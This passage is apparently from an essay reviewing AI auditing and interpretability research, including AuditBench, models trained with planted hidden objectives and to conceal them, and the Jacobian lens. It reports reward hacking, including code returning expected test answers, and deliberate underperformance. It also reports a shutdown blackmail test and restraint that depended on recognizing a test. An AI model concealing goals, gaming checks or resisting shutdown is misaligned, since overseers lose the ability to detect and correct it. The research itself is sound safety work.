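Random directions also diverted the player in about three levels out of ten, and their success varied a lot, so merely disturbing the network accounts for some of the effect. The remaining difference is large, especially in the third layer. The plans also became readable at about the point in training when the network began to solve more levels if given extra time, as one would expect if it were using that time to plan.

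The Sokoban network learned to plan without a built-in planner, so designers can't prevent planning just by leaving a planner out. A rule that only declared agent variables may call the planning routine depends on somebody knowing where that routine is. In this network the plan is spread over the board, with a fragment at every square, and an auditor who examined one square would find only a direction.

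The result is less worrying for a predictor, because this network learned from rewards for solving puzzles, which directly favour planning. Bush and colleagues also knew roughly what to look for, since a Sokoban plan consists almost entirely of steps and pushes. They took the labels for their probes from the player's later actions. An auditor looking for a firm's plan to dominate a market would have no such list of steps, and couldn't wait ten years for the firm's actions to provide labels.

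### Audits of models with planted aims

To test whether an auditor would find an undeclared goal, researchers can plant one in a model. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score a model's answers, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and to conceal that it was doing so. They then challenged four teams who didn't know about the objective to discover it. Some teams had black-box access, so they could only give the model inputs and read its outputs, while others had white-box access, which includes the model's internals. Three of the four teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In a similar game, black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

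Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, and built 56 models for it to examine. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or steering conversations so that users become emotionally attached. The researchers planted each behaviour by training the model either on conversations that demonstrate it or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, and for half of them they used a stricter method that penalizes confessions directly.

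The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. At the end, the investigator made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

| Further tool | Needs access to internals | Success |
|---|---|---|
| none | no | 35.5% |
| many continuations of raw text, with no chat format | no | 58.0% |
| many messages that the model writes in the user's place | no | 53.2% |
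| many answers whose opening words the tool supplies | no | 51.6% |
| steering towards honesty | yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools only sample text from the model. Each uses a second language model to write a varied set of prompts, and without those prompts the same methods did no better than plain chat. One hidden behaviour was to give Anthropic researchers nothing but praise. When the model wrote messages in the user's place, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator inferred the hidden behaviour from that clue.

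Tools that read a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. With the stricter training, the tools lowered the rate by nearly four points. Steering models towards honesty hurt the investigation because they often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

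A tool can also find the right evidence without helping the investigator. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Better investigators may do better, as Sheshadri and colleagues expect.

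These success rates probably overstate how well the tools work. The investigator knew there was something to find, and Sheshadri and colleagues included no models without planted behaviours, which would have measured false alarms. They also warn that planting a behaviour by brief training changes a small part of the network in a fairly readable way, so a goal that developed gradually might be harder to find. Several of the behaviours, such as becoming increasingly cheerful as a conversation goes on, aren't goals. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2 per cent.

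### Would an explanation mention the agent?

The Scientist AI design relies on explanations in words, so it matters whether a network can put into words what it computes with. Gurnee and colleagues studied this in Claude models with a method that they call the Jacobian lens. For every layer $\ell$ it uses the average

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

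where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activations at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the activations of the last layer at the same token or a later one. $J_\ell$ shows how a small change in the middle of the network affects its later output, averaged over a thousand prompts. Researchers can use it to turn any set of activations into a ranked list of words that those activations make the model more likely to output at some point.

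The words the lens shows often name steps that appear in neither the question nor the answer. When the model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answers 8, and the lens shows "spider". When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. In a test of 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such replacements changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer to the matching new one 70 per cent of the time.

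The lens can also show a plan. The model had to complete a couplet beginning "The soldier marched into the night". The lens showed "fight" before the model wrote the second line, although nobody had declared a variable for the rhyme. Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, so the network was choosing earlier words to suit a later one.

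These word directions account for at most about a tenth of the variation in the activations, but they matter most for what the model can report. Gurnee and colleagues split the representation of a concept into a part made of word directions and a remainder, then replaced one concept with another in each part separately. The new concept became one of the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials when they changed the first part, and in 5 per cent when they changed the remainder, although the remainder contained over 90 per cent of the variation.

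**Some computations don't depend on the words the lens shows.** In one test, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens had shown "Spanish" during all three tasks, but the continuation didn't depend on that direction.

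In another test, the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, which required tracking how many characters each line contained. No numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked the model for the count, numbers appeared, and replacing them changed its answer but not where it broke lines.

The same could happen with a motive. A predictor might use one representation of an author's wish to sell a drug to predict her next sentence, and a separate one to answer questions about that wish. An auditor could then read a correct probability for "the author is selling" from the second representation, but changing it would not change the predictions. This differs from beliefs that a network can't express, because the network in the Spanish test can express the information but predicts from another copy of it.

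The line counts did appear in the lens when the model was asked about them, which is mildly encouraging for the idea of asking a model a standard question about motives for every text. Gurnee and colleagues also trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to state relevant ethical principles when interrupted during a task and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved on tasks that nobody interrupted, and removing the new word directions mostly undid the improvement. Training a system to put an author's aim into words might likewise lead it to use those words in its predictions, but nobody seems to have tried this.

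**A model's stated argument can also leave out what the lens shows.** Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no agreed answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its reply so that it chose the option it had previously rejected. "BUT" ranked high in the lens immediately afterwards, but the model went on to argue for the option in 88 per cent of cases. When they forced a factual error instead, it nearly always corrected itself or stopped. The researchers interpreted the "BUT" as an unvoiced objection, though they didn't intervene on it to test whether it has any effect.

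In one blackmail test, an AI assistant learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, and in 71 per cent of them its written reasoning called the situation a test. When researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", that figure fell to 3 per cent, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 runs. It still declined in most runs, but the change is causal evidence that its usual restraint depended partly on recognizing the test, which an auditor who only counted blackmail attempts would have missed.

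### When a search finds nothing

Gurnee and colleagues also tried the lens on the model that Marks and colleagues had trained with the hidden objective of appeasing scoring systems. The lens showed the words "reward" and "bias" at the start of the model's replies, even when the question was what 17 times 23 is. It never showed them in a comparison model without the hidden objective. An older and simpler method, which reads the middle layers as if they were the last one, showed neither word at the same places in the same model, so someone using only that method would have seen no sign of the objective.

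Persona directions call for similar caution. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) audits openly available models and finds that the usual method of contrasting examples misses some directions, including one for malicious behaviour. It also cites a proof that steering vectors are not identifiable, which roughly means that we can't tell from a vector's effects whether it is the one the network uses.

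The Jacobian lens covers only concepts whose name is a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that all strategic reasoning passes through the words it finds, and they note that a well-practised form of misbehaviour might not. A positive finding backed by an intervention can establish that a network uses a plan or belief that nobody labelled. But when a method finds nothing, this rules out only what it could have detected, and no current method is guaranteed to detect every agent.

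None of these networks had the training that the Scientist AI's designers propose, which uses contextualized data and gives no feedback from the consequences of the network's answers. The kind of training evidently matters. When a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and adds that the pain is gone, the lens shows "unsafe" and "dangerous" in a Claude model trained as an assistant, but "pain" and "feels" at the same point in the version trained only to predict text. The assistant's point of view is already present in the first model while it processes the user's message.

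The toxic persona finding should carry over to the Scientist AI better than the Sokoban finding. The persona feature was already in the text-predicting version of GPT-4o, and representing characters and their beliefs helps a model predict human writing. The Sokoban planner developed because the network was rewarded for solving puzzles, and the Scientist AI's training is meant to contain nothing comparable.
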